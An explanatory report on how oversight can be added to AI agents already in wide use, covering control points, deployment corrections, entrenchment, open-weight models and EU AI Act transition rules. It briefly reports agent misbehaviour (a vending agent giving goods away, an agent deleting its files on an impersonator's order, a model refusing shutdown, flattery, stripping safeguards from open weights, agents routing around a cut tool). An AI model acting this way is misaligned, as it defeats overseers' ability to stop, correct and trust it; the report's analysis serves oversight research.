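# Retrofitting oversight onto AI agents after widespread deployment

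## What a deployed AI agent is and who can still control it

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions for its user, such as writing code, sending messages or moving money. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and waits for the next question, an agent takes a goal, breaks it into steps and carries them out, often without anyone approving each one. Such products have multiplied quickly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, of which 24 had come out or gained major agentic features within the previous two years.

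Retrofitting oversight means adding a safeguard or a duty to agents that people already use. It is needed when people discover that nobody can properly see what a widely used agent does, stop it, correct it or answer for it. Each party's options then depend on which parts of the agent it controls, and one party seldom controls them all.

### The parts of an agent

A hypothetical manufacturer with a few hundred employees uses a purchasing agent to watch stock levels, ask suppliers for quotes, place orders and schedule payments. When cartons run low, the agent's program, which is ordinary software running in a loop, sends text to the model, the trained system that produces the agent's text. The program's text contains the stock figures, the company's purchasing rules and a list of available tools. The model returns a request to ask two suppliers for quotes on 4,000 cartons, and the program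 carries it out by calling a tool, in this case a connection to the company's email. When the quotes arrive, the program includes them in the next text it sends to the model, and the loop repeats until the order is placed and the payment is scheduled.

To do any of this, the program needs credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open accounts at the email service, the suppliers' ordering sites and the bank. It also has a memory, usually files or a database, that keeps notes between runs, such as which supplier delivers late. The program and the model usually run on separate servers operated by different firms.

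The legal scholar Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that a model's refusal to shut down is only text, which takes effect only if the agent's program acts on it. The program is conventional software, so revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it whatever the model writes.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run an agent rather like the manufacturer's. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Claude managed an office vending machine, choosing stock, finding suppliers and setting prices. It found the specialty drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to anyone who pressed for them, and finished the month at a loss. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered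 live fish. Gardhouse and colleagues stress that the result came from a long run of decisions rather than a single faulty output. An inspection of the model alone could easily miss such a problem.

### Three ways to deploy the same agent

The manufacturer could obtain its purchasing agent in three ways, and the choice settles most of what anyone can do later.

A customer could rent the agent from the company that developed the model, as with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI controls both the model and the program, runs the agent on its own virtual computer, and has it ask the user for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout.

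It could instead buy the agent from a software vendor that builds on another company's hosted model, which stays on the servers of its developer or a cloud company. This is the common arrangement. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents they indexed rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, and that only the leading AI companies and Chinese developers run their own models. Their example is Breeze, from the business-software company HubSpot. Customers set up an agent by filling in templates, HubSpot's software runs it, and an OpenAI model generates the text. Customers may use the agent in ways HubSpot did not foresee, and they have no way to inspect how the model behaves.

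The manufacturer could instead download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can copy and run, and build the agent around it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the benefits as private local use, customisation, independent auditing and less dependence on a few providers. It also says that a developer that hosts a model can monitor and rate-limit its use, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these things for a downloaded copy, and the new holder can alter the model without the developer's knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that users can trivially disable the protective tools that developers release alongside the weights. People have already further trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically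 to switch off safeguards.

For the purchasing agent, control then divides roughly as follows.

| | Developer's own hosted agent | Vendor's agent on a hosted model | Agent on downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the agent's actions | The developer, for everything on its servers; the manufacturer, for what the product displays and its own systems record | The vendor sees the program's steps, the developer sees text going to and from the model, the manufacturer sees its own records; **nobody** sees the whole | The manufacturer, if it keeps logs; **nobody** sees across companies |
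| Cut its access to the model | The developer, for one customer or all; the manufacturer, by ending its use | The vendor, for one customer or all; the developer, for the vendor's whole product; the manufacturer, by ending its use | The manufacturer; a cloud operator, if the machine is rented; **nobody** for all copies |
| Change the model | The developer | The developer changes the model; the vendor chooses which model the agent calls | The manufacturer, for its own copy; **nobody** for all copies |
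| Revoke its credentials | The manufacturer, and the bank, suppliers and services that issued them | The same | The same |
| Undo orders, payments and messages already sent | **Nobody**, by halting the agent; a supplier or bank may agree to cancel | The same | The same |

Revoking credentials is the most reliable control across the three arrangements. The bank can cancel the agent's payment key whether the model runs in OpenAI's data centre or on the manufacturer's own servers. But this has to be done one company at a time. If a fault in a popular model leads ten thousand purchasing agents to overpay, only a party that controls the model can correct them all at once, and no such party exists when companies run downloaded weights.

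The owner of the machines might fill part of this gap. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that running open-weight models at scale still takes specialised processors, mostly in central clusters that few can afford, so the cluster's operator can still intervene. This argument is weaker for the manufacturer, because one company's purchasing agent needs little computing power. If the model runs on a server in the manufacturer's own building, no cloud operator can intervene.

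Even a party that can intervene may have less control than it expects. Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, the connections to tools, the program's server, the model's servers, the processors and the power supply. If the developer stops the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the manufacturer cuts off one tool, the program may retry or find another route. If it shuts down the program's server, the program can start again elsewhere. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators would need. No law or standard in Perez's survey provides for a halt at several of these places at once.

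### Oversight as four abilities

Oversight here means being able to see what an agent does, stop it, correct it and hold someone responsible for it. Oversight of an agent can be strong in one of these respects and very weak in another.

Seeing requires a record that someone can read in time to act on it. Of the 30 agents in the index, Staufer and colleagues found ten that give a detailed trace of their actions. Twelve offer no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit. Stopping looks better on paper, since 20 of the 30 document a way to pause or stop. Four do not, although they act autonomously, and Breeze is among them. On some business platforms the only choice is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, so the manufacturer could not halt a runaway carton order without also halting everything else. (The index rests on public documents, without tests,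 so a missing entry may mean a missing control or only missing paperwork.)

Perez had two language models independently classify some 1,400 reported incidents of harm involving AI systems, and in about 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring mostly lacked the legal authority for one, while cases involving physical harms and agents mostly lacked the technical capacity, which a builder could have put in at the start. Reported incidents are a skewed sample, so the 80% is no guide to AI use in general. The difference between the two groups still matters for retrofitting, because a new law can grant authority much faster than it can create a missing control.

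Correcting an agent means changing the model, the program, the permissions or the memory so that the fault does not recur, and repairing the damage where possible. Deciding who is responsible is harder. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) traces a chain from the developer through the firms that adapt the model to the business that uses it, and on to the people its actions affect. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how a manufacturer buys cartons. The manufacturer may never learn of those weaknesses, because firms higher up the chain keep them confidential or have not noticed them. Some faults appear only when the parts are combined. Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible and assign the others a share that reflects their knowledge and control.

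Building in these abilities before deployment is mostly a matter of design. The manufacturer can require a manager's approval for purchases above a set sum before the agent places its first order. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends such approval for irreversible or high-value deals, together with contract terms that fix cancellation periods, arbitrators and standards of evidence. Taking the same steps a year later means reopening terms with every supplier and finding staff to approve orders the agent has been placing unattended. Some information needed for oversight will be permanently missing, since a log started in March does not include what the agent bought in January. By then the company may also depend on the agent enough to make any interruption expensive.

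Credentials pose a similar problem. If the agent uses the purchasing manager's own login, revoking that login locks the manager out too. Agents can also hand tasks to sub-agents that have their own access and may keep running after the parent agent stops. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a cascade in which revoking one credential invalidates every credential derived from it, including those held by sub-agents. This works only if the credentials were linked when they were issued.

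A hastily added stop control can make matters worse. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A usable stop control has to check who is giving the order and run where the agent cannot alter or bypass it.

### Deployment corrections

Much of the thinking about what to do after release goes back to *Deployment corrections* (2023), by O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. The paper covers what a developer should do when testing before release has missed a danger, or when a model becomes dangerous later because users find ways to get more out of it. It recommends that developers plan their response in advance, an approach borrowed from how companies prepare for cybersecurity break-ins.

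The measures fall into five groups, which a developer can combine:

- User-based restrictions block particular people or groups, or keep access open only to an approved list.
- Access frequency limits cap the number of prompts, users, applications or calls to outside tools.
- Capability or feature restrictions filter what the model produces, shorten the text it can take in at once, or limit its autonomy, for instance by barring it from setting itself new sub-goals.
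- Use case restrictions forbid high-stakes applications or take tools away.
- Shutdown ranges from pulling a model off the market to cutting the power or destroying the model.

A developer could make the purchasing agent call the ordering tool less often, or let it compare quotes but not buy. These narrower measures matter because shutting down the model breaks whatever customers have built on it, which O'Brien and colleagues expected would make developers hesitate to do it.

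One of their scenarios concerns agents. A company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour, without changing the model, and home-made agents that used to stall after a few minutes become practical. Startups sell them widely. Journalists then discover that someone has used them to destabilise a small country's government. The company informs government agencies and restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved, safety-critical customers. It lifts the limit some months later, once it has identified the culprits and added tracking.

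The process has four stages. In preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets the thresholds that will trigger a response, decides who may order one, and agrees fallbacks with customers, such as an older model, simpler software or human staff. O'Brien and colleagues want these corrections written into contracts, so that a customer cannot treat an emergency restriction as a breach. Monitoring covers repeated tests of the released model, checks on its inputs and outputs, and reports from users and the press. Staff then sort real incidents from false alarms, which is difficult because people learn to ignore alarms when there are too many.

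Execution includes both containment and remediation. Disabling one user's account may contain an incident within minutes, while removing the underlying fault may take retraining and extensive testing. Follow-up includes deciding whether to bring the model back at all. O'Brien and colleagues set a very high bar for restoring a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, and ask for a review of why the earlier checks failed.

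How narrowly a developer can restrict a model depends on preparation, as a case from June 2026 showed. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In principle, this called for a user-based restriction, the mildest group in the framework. Perez reports that Anthropic had no way to sort users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Access came back in stages, ending with a worldwide return on 1 July, after the company had trained a filter against the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order.

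Its creators limited the framework to models behind an interface that the developer or another upstream party controls, and they considered the restrictions largely unenforceable for open models. The framework is also written mainly for developers, so it gives the vendor and the manufacturer little guidance.

Later work has filled in some of this. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a follow-up, places the corrections inside a wider defence and treats continuous logging as essential to them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) comes closest to the purchasing agent's situation because it divides the work between the organisation that uses an AI system and the provider. The organisation disconnects compromised integrations and disables affected applications, while the provider revokes access, rolls back to a version known to be safe or restricts what agents can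 do. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a new engineering tool, NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in isolation and invalidates their old credentials by issuing new ones at each restart.

Formal commitments have changed less. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that developers' safety policies commonly include conditions for halting deployment plans, but these conditions govern the decision to deploy. Perez read the 2025 and 2026 frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found nothing about halting a model already running. Seven of the forty laws, standards and company frameworks in his survey contain a binding requirement to stop. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) takes a somewhat more hopeful view of governments, and treats China's rules on registration and security assessment before release as groundwork for emergency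 response.

Five options remain for agents already in use. Recall takes the agent back from its users or disables it for them. Rollback returns it to an earlier version or removes an ability or permission, such as the purchasing agent's power to pay without approval. Repair in place changes the model, the program or its surroundings while the agent stays in service. Mandatory monitoring requires developers, vendors or users to collect and report evidence of how the agent behaves. Liability and compulsory insurance put the cost of harm on a party that could have prevented it, in the hope that it will act without being ordered to.

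## Why agents become costly to withdraw

All five options become harder to carry out once people rely on an agent. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, or the dilemma of control.

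Croy recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908, people could easily have altered the car's design, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time those harms were plain, other technologies had developed around the car, and changing one meant changing many. Collingridge called this entrenchment. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct easily.

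Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that early on nobody can tell how much of it is worth paying for. He also thinks the dilemma is too stark, since most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. Anthropic's vending-machine trials provided this kind of partial knowledge, with small losses.

Control can still work after a technology is in wide use. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, gives the example of coal-fired power in the United States, which had depended on coal for generations. Estimated deaths from respiratory illness caused by coal-fired power fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. According to the article, control has worked well where people understood how the harm arose, and also where a few competent organisations ran the technology, as in civil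 aviation. It has worked badly where a technology's capabilities were diffuse and hard to define, or where the danger depended on how people responded to it. Hosted models somewhat resemble civil aviation because a few companies run them, but downloaded models resemble it much less.

### Entrenchment, popularity and lock-in

An agent is entrenched when people and organisations depend on it so much that removing it would be very disruptive. An agent can have many users without being entrenched. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, and the executives surveyed used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. Most of these firms could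 probably have given up their AI tools without much disruption.

Contractual lock-in is different from entrenchment. A customer who has signed for three years may have to pay to leave, but the contract has an end date, and nobody may be using the agent. Entrenchment can also arise without a contract. The delivery company DoorDash told a congressional inquiry that it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese model developer and had paid none of them. It still estimated that replacing one Chinese model would take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

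Estimates of adoption vary widely with the question and with who answers it. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, 40% said theirs was scaling up agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which uses a nationally representative sample and counts AI of every kind, found that 17% to 20% of businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which also uses Census data, found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. Of those adopters, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions.

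Whether companies have changed how they work is a better clue to how entrenched agents are. Genpact, a business-services company that has an interest in the results, found that 79% of its survey respondents had agents in production and 20% used them broadly and consistently across functions. Only 9% had finished reorganising their operations, as EconoTimes reported in *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026). Agents are therefore common in large companies, but few companies seem to depend on them deeply yet.

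### Workflows rebuilt around the agent

Before the hypothetical manufacturer bought its purchasing agent, a clerk counted stock every Monday and telephoned suppliers. A year later, the company keeps fewer cartons in the warehouse because the agent reorders daily. Suppliers send their quotes in the format the agent reads best, and nobody counts the stock on Mondays anymore. If the company switched off the agent now, its packing line would run out of cartons within days.

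Companies have moved large volumes of work in this way. Airbnb told the congressional inquiry that a customised version of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, powers its assistant for guests and hosts. Chinese models help the assistant handle about 80,000 exchanges a day. Another customised version of Qwen summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls daily. If a person needed two minutes for each summary (an invented figure), Airbnb would need more than a thousand full-time staff to do that work. Going without the summaries would be cheaper, but it would slow down the people who use them.

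Coding agents may create a slower kind of dependence. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with such agents. A company that builds its own software this way has no vendor to call when the software breaks. If its programmers never learned how the code works, the company may need the agent to maintain it.

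Companies can also reduce their agents' autonomy. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 56% of surveyed organisations with autonomous agents let them make some changes to live software on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year. The figure had been 75% a month earlier, though the drop may partly reflect who answered the survey. A company that keeps a human approver also keeps someone who knows the process when the agent stops.

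### Skills and staff lost

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are to take over. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the idea to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". A supervisor has to follow a long plan, the tools in use and a fast stream of intermediate results while doing their own work. Most requests for approval are harmless, so the supervisor starts approving by habit. Eventually the supervisor no longer understands the work well enough to spot a bad decision or to do the job without the agent.

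In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) studied 17 software developers, most of whom used agents daily. The developers set limits in advance, planned jointly with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. But they settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for instance by treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own large technology company, so practice elsewhere may differ. The researchers expect less experienced users to find oversight harder.

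Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on users' approvals, so tired supervisors who accept any fluent explanation reward fluency. The next version may then produce confident summaries that are even easier to approve without checking. They do not demonstrate this loop in a deployed agent.

Their wider case rests largely on research into older automation, chatbots and essay writing. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for someone to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan that is already running. The distinction is fair, but it does not show how fast skills decay. Measuring that would require testing the same supervisors before and after months of working with agents, which neither paper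 did.

If the effect is large, it makes both halves of Collingridge's dilemma worse, because the people best placed to notice an agent's harms become less able to notice them as the company grows more dependent on the agent. Public documents would not help them much. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 research papers, technical documents and similar sources on agents. Of these, 40 clearly described the agent's access to tools, and two clearly described a way to recover from a wrong action.

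There is less evidence that companies have already lost the staff. In McKinsey's survey, 39% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce in the coming year. A year earlier, 32% had expected a reduction, but only about half that share later reported one. Most companies therefore still employ people who could take the work back, although they may be out of practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that staff regularly do the task without AI, and that employers plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether anyone catches them. The manufacturer could have its buyers place a week's orders by hand every quarter.

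### Software that depends on the agent

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China examined how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They found that Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor, had based its flagship Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned of this only when an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. Until then, Cursor's customers did not know they were relying on it, and would not have known that an order to stop using Moonshot's models applied to them.

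DoorDash's answers suggest that the time needed to replace a model depends heavily on how it is integrated with other systems. The company had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. The six-month estimate for switching applied to one model embedded in a larger system. DoorDash said it could switch almost immediately for most of its other uses.

Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* that the committees had warned removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In their foreword, the two chairmen use those figures for earlier technology, chiefly network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress funded a $5 billion program to "rip and replace". They write that replacing AI models "can take months of work", but they expect the national problem to grow if nothing changes, partly because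 a renamed model inside another product is much harder to find than a radio on a mast. The longer estimate is therefore a forecast based on earlier technology, made by politicians arguing for American alternatives. DoorDash's estimate of six months comes from the company that runs the system.

### Users' attachment

People also grow attached to particular models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users had come to treat the older model as a friend or a writing partner, and they protested so strongly that OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. Sam Altman, the chief executive, conceded that the sudden removal had been a mistake. In January 2026, OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February.

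The six months between the two attempts made the difference, because most users moved to newer models while the old one was still available, and OpenAI adjusted the newer models' personality in response to complaints. Only a tiny share of users remained on the old model, but the user base was so large that this was still a great many people, and some felt the loss keenly.

People used GPT-4o mainly for conversation, and few buyers will become attached to an agent that orders cartons. Users are more likely to become attached to a personal agent that has managed their correspondence for years. Protest is also a poor measure of what users would lose, because they may protest most over losing a trait that harms them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred flattering models and trusted them more, and OpenAI had already reversed one GPT-4o update, in April 2025, for excessive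 flattery.

### Copies beyond anyone's reach

Open-weight models are difficult to withdraw both because of the cost and because nobody can find all the copies. The House chairmen describe how a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash paid the developers, so there are no sales records for compiling a list of users. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, calls Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" in global competition.

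The chairmen want to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to have suppliers list the models inside their products in an "AI bill of materials". Contractors would probably comply with these rules, but attackers would not. The chairmen cite public reports that whoever broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in autumn 2026 used an open-source hacking tool powered by a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. They also say that stripping the safeguards from one recent Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

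### When withdrawal pays

A simple rule can combine these costs with the harm an agent does. Let *h* be the daily harm if all use continues, *s* the daily harm if everyone used the likely substitute instead, and *d* the daily cost of stopping all use. Let *c* be the share of use that a withdrawal stops, and *a* the share of harm the withdrawal prevents.

If nobody acts, the harm is *h* a day. After a withdrawal, the remaining users still cause (1 − *a*)*h*, those who switched cause *as* with the substitute, and the disruption costs *cd*. Withdrawal is worthwhile when these three add up to less than *h*, which simplifies to:

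*a*(*h* − *s*) > *cd*

The formula assumes that people who were careless with the old agent will be just as careless with the new one. Every quantity must be in the same unit, usually money, and a rare disaster counts as its probability times its cost.

Suppose a fault leads ten thousand purchasing agents to overpay by a total of $500,000 a day, which is *h*. All the figures here are invented. Hurried staff and substitute agents would waste $100,000 a day, and stopping every agent would cost $200,000 a day in delays and overtime. The balance then depends on who complies.

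| Invented case | Use stopped (*c*) | Harm prevented (*a*) | Daily benefit, *a*(*h* − *s*) | Daily cost, *cd* | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users equally risky | 80% | 80% | $320,000 | $160,000 | +$160,000 |
| Careful users comply, reckless ones do not | 80% | 20% | $80,000 | $160,000 | −$80,000 |
| Vendor cuts off only the worst offenders | 10% | 50% | $200,000 | $20,000 | +$180,000 |

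When *a* equals *c*, the two cancel, and even an incomplete withdrawal is worthwhile if *h* − *s* exceeds *d*. In the second case, the companies that read the notice and switch off their agents are mostly those that already had a manager checking large orders. They bear nearly all the disruption, although they were causing little of the harm. With these figures, a withdrawal that stops 80% of use must prevent at least 40% of the harm to break even.

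Cutting off the worst tenth of users works better than either broad withdrawal, which is a good reason to want the user-based restrictions that O'Brien and colleagues list first. But someone has to be able to identify those users and shut them out, and nobody can do that across all copies of a downloaded model.

Entrenchment raises *d*, the daily cost of stopping the agent. If another year of dependence raised that cost from $200,000 to $450,000, even a withdrawal that reached every user would lose money, although the agent had become no more harmful. The cost can be higher for a company that acts alone, because its competitors keep their agents running. It is probably highest in the first days after the agent stops and falls as companies find substitutes, so a decision-maker should add up the costs and benefits of stopping over the whole period. For a system like DoorDash's embedded model,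 that period could be six months.

The result can also depend on what replaces the agent. If customers who lose a hosted agent move to downloaded models without safeguards, *s* may exceed *h*, and then withdrawal does harm however many people comply. A tested fallback lowers both *s* and *d*, which favors withdrawal. The hardest number to estimate is usually *h*, because companies that never kept proper logs cannot tell how much their agents have overpaid.

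### Swapping the model

Roads and power grids take decades to replace, whereas changing an agent's model can mean editing one line in a configuration file. Collingridge's criteria support this objection to the claim that agents become hard to withdraw. Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge, whose cases included nuclear power and the space shuttle, associated inflexibility with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. A company that rents a purchasing agent has none of these itself.

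Replacing a model can be easy for a company that tests alternatives itself. DoorDash's automated code reviewer sends simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection Into a Governance Test*. DoorDash's researchers reported that on their own benchmark this pair beat the two Claude models then in use, at lower cost.

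But DoorDash has its own AI research team. The manufacturer has no benchmark, so it might have to let a new model place real orders to find out whether it reads suppliers' quotes correctly. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, customers without a tested alternative had to test replacements in a hurry. There are also fewer alternatives than there appear to be, since nearly all the agents Staufer and colleagues indexed run on three model families. If those families share a weakness, *s* is almost as large as *h* and the swap achieves little.

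The objection therefore holds for many models but is much weaker for the agent as a whole. A new model runs in the same program, with the same credentials and the same notes about which supplier delivers late. The warehouse still has too few cartons to last through a pause, and the clerk who did the Monday count has not come back. If the mistake was to let any agent pay invoices unattended, changing the model does not correct it.

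## Whether new rules reach agents already in use

A government could correct that mistake by law, for instance by requiring a person to approve every large payment. It would then have to decide what to do about the agents that companies already run. It could exempt them, which lawyers call grandfathering, give their owners a deadline to comply, or apply the rule to each agent only when someone next changes it significantly.

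New rules can exempt products already on the market or give their users time to comply. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers only products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. US regulators gave truckers with older electronic logging recorders two extra years to replace them.

### The case for exemption and the case against

The manufacturer bought its purchasing agent lawfully, reduced its carton stocks and gave the clerk other work. A retroactive rule changes the terms of that purchase. Adding an approval step to an existing agent also costs more than designing one into a new agent. Some vendors will have closed, leaving nobody who can add the step.

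But the oldest agents probably have the weakest controls, so an exemption leaves out the agents that most need the rule. It also gives owners a reason to keep old agents in use. Under the Clean Air Act, new coal plants in the United States had to meet strict emission limits, while most existing plants were exempt until their owners made a major modification. Many utilities kept old plants running for decades and went to court over whether large rebuilds were only routine maintenance. An exemption also makes new vendors bear costs that their established competitors avoid, which weakens the argument that it is fair.

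The effect of exempting existing agents depends on how quickly owners replace or significantly change them. If a share *r* of the remaining exempt agents is replaced or significantly changed each year, a share (1 − *r*)^*t* is still exempt after *t* years. After four years, about 6% are still exempt if *r* is 50%, and about 66% if it is 10%. The exemption itself lowers *r*, because owners who replace or significantly change an agent must then comply with the new rules. Because *r* is an average, it also obscures the worst cases, which are agents whose owners never update them and are unlikely to be watching them closely.

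### Article 111 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the European Union's main law on AI. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, meaning those intended for listed purposes such as hiring, education and policing, or for safety functions in products that already need outside approval. Suppliers must document these systems, manage their risks and make human oversight possible.

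Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents by what they do. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, and one that checks invoices and triggers payments becomes high-risk if it also judges creditworthiness. The purchasing agent is therefore probably outside these duties, whatever its age. If the manufacturer also rented a hiring agent to rank job applicants, the vendor could not avoid the high-risk classification by splitting the job into small steps, because the European Commission's draft guidelines, as the law firm Arthur Cox describes them, also cover agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

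The transitional rules are in the EU AI Act's *Article 111*, which treats existing systems and models very differently depending on what they are.

| Already on the market | Before | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for listed purposes, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until a significant change in design |
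| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | The same dates | Must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |
| General-purpose models, such as those behind most agents | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Had to mark their output as AI-generated by 2 December 2026 |
| Prohibited practices | No cut-off | Banned for old and new systems alike |

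Recital 177, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read the Act, justifies the exemption as a way to provide legal certainty, give companies time to adapt, and avoid disruption for people already using AI systems. Public authorities are an exception, for reasons of accountability. A city council's hiring agent therefore has a compliance deadline, unlike the manufacturer's.

The first two dates in the table are new. The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for listed purposes and a year later for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. These amendments came into force six days before the first duties were due to begin (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

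The postponement also enlarged the exempt group, because the cut-off for existing systems moved with the start date. Under the original text, a hiring agent first sold in November 2027 would have had to comply from the outset, but now it may never have to. In a recital to the amendments, the European Parliament and Council of the EU add that one lawful sale before the cut-off exempts every later copy of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. The vendor could sell its hiring agent to one customer in November 2027 and to ten thousand more the following year, and every copy would be exempt.

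The amendments did not change the deadline for older general-purpose models, but meeting it may not alter the models much. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the Commission's guidelines do not require developers to retrain an old model or make it "unlearn" data if that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, or if information about the training data is missing. Developers must disclose and justify such cases.

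Models released after August 2025, including all the current leading ones, have no grace period. The Commission has been able to enforce their developers' duties since 2 August 2026, and can order a recall (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For the next year, then, the Commission can act against the company that made the hiring agent's model, but the vendor that built the agent has no high-risk duties yet.

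### What counts as a significant change

Recital 177 equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the system's first conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the requirements) and that either affects compliance or alters the purpose the provider had assessed. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. It excludes changes a system makes to itself by continuing to learn, if the provider set limits on those changes in advance and assessed them.

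An agent's model, prompts and tools may all change within a few weeks. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies, applies the definition of "substantial modification" to a retailer's system for screening job applicants. The personnel department starts using the system to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate them.

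Other changes are harder to classify. The department might retrain the system on the past year's applications, or use the vendor's settings page to reweight the scores and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one. Any of these could change who gets an interview, but CERRE finds no clear answer in the Act on how to classify them. Much depends on how broadly the provider described its plans in the first assessment, which gives providers a reason to describe them broadly.

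The manufacturer's exempt hiring agent never had a first assessment, so nobody recorded which changes were planned or established that the agent complied. Regulators will need another starting point, such as the agent's design on 2 December 2027. That would work only if the vendor kept a dated record of the model version, prompts, tools and permissions. CERRE points out that general-purpose assistants also lack an assessed baseline. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines.

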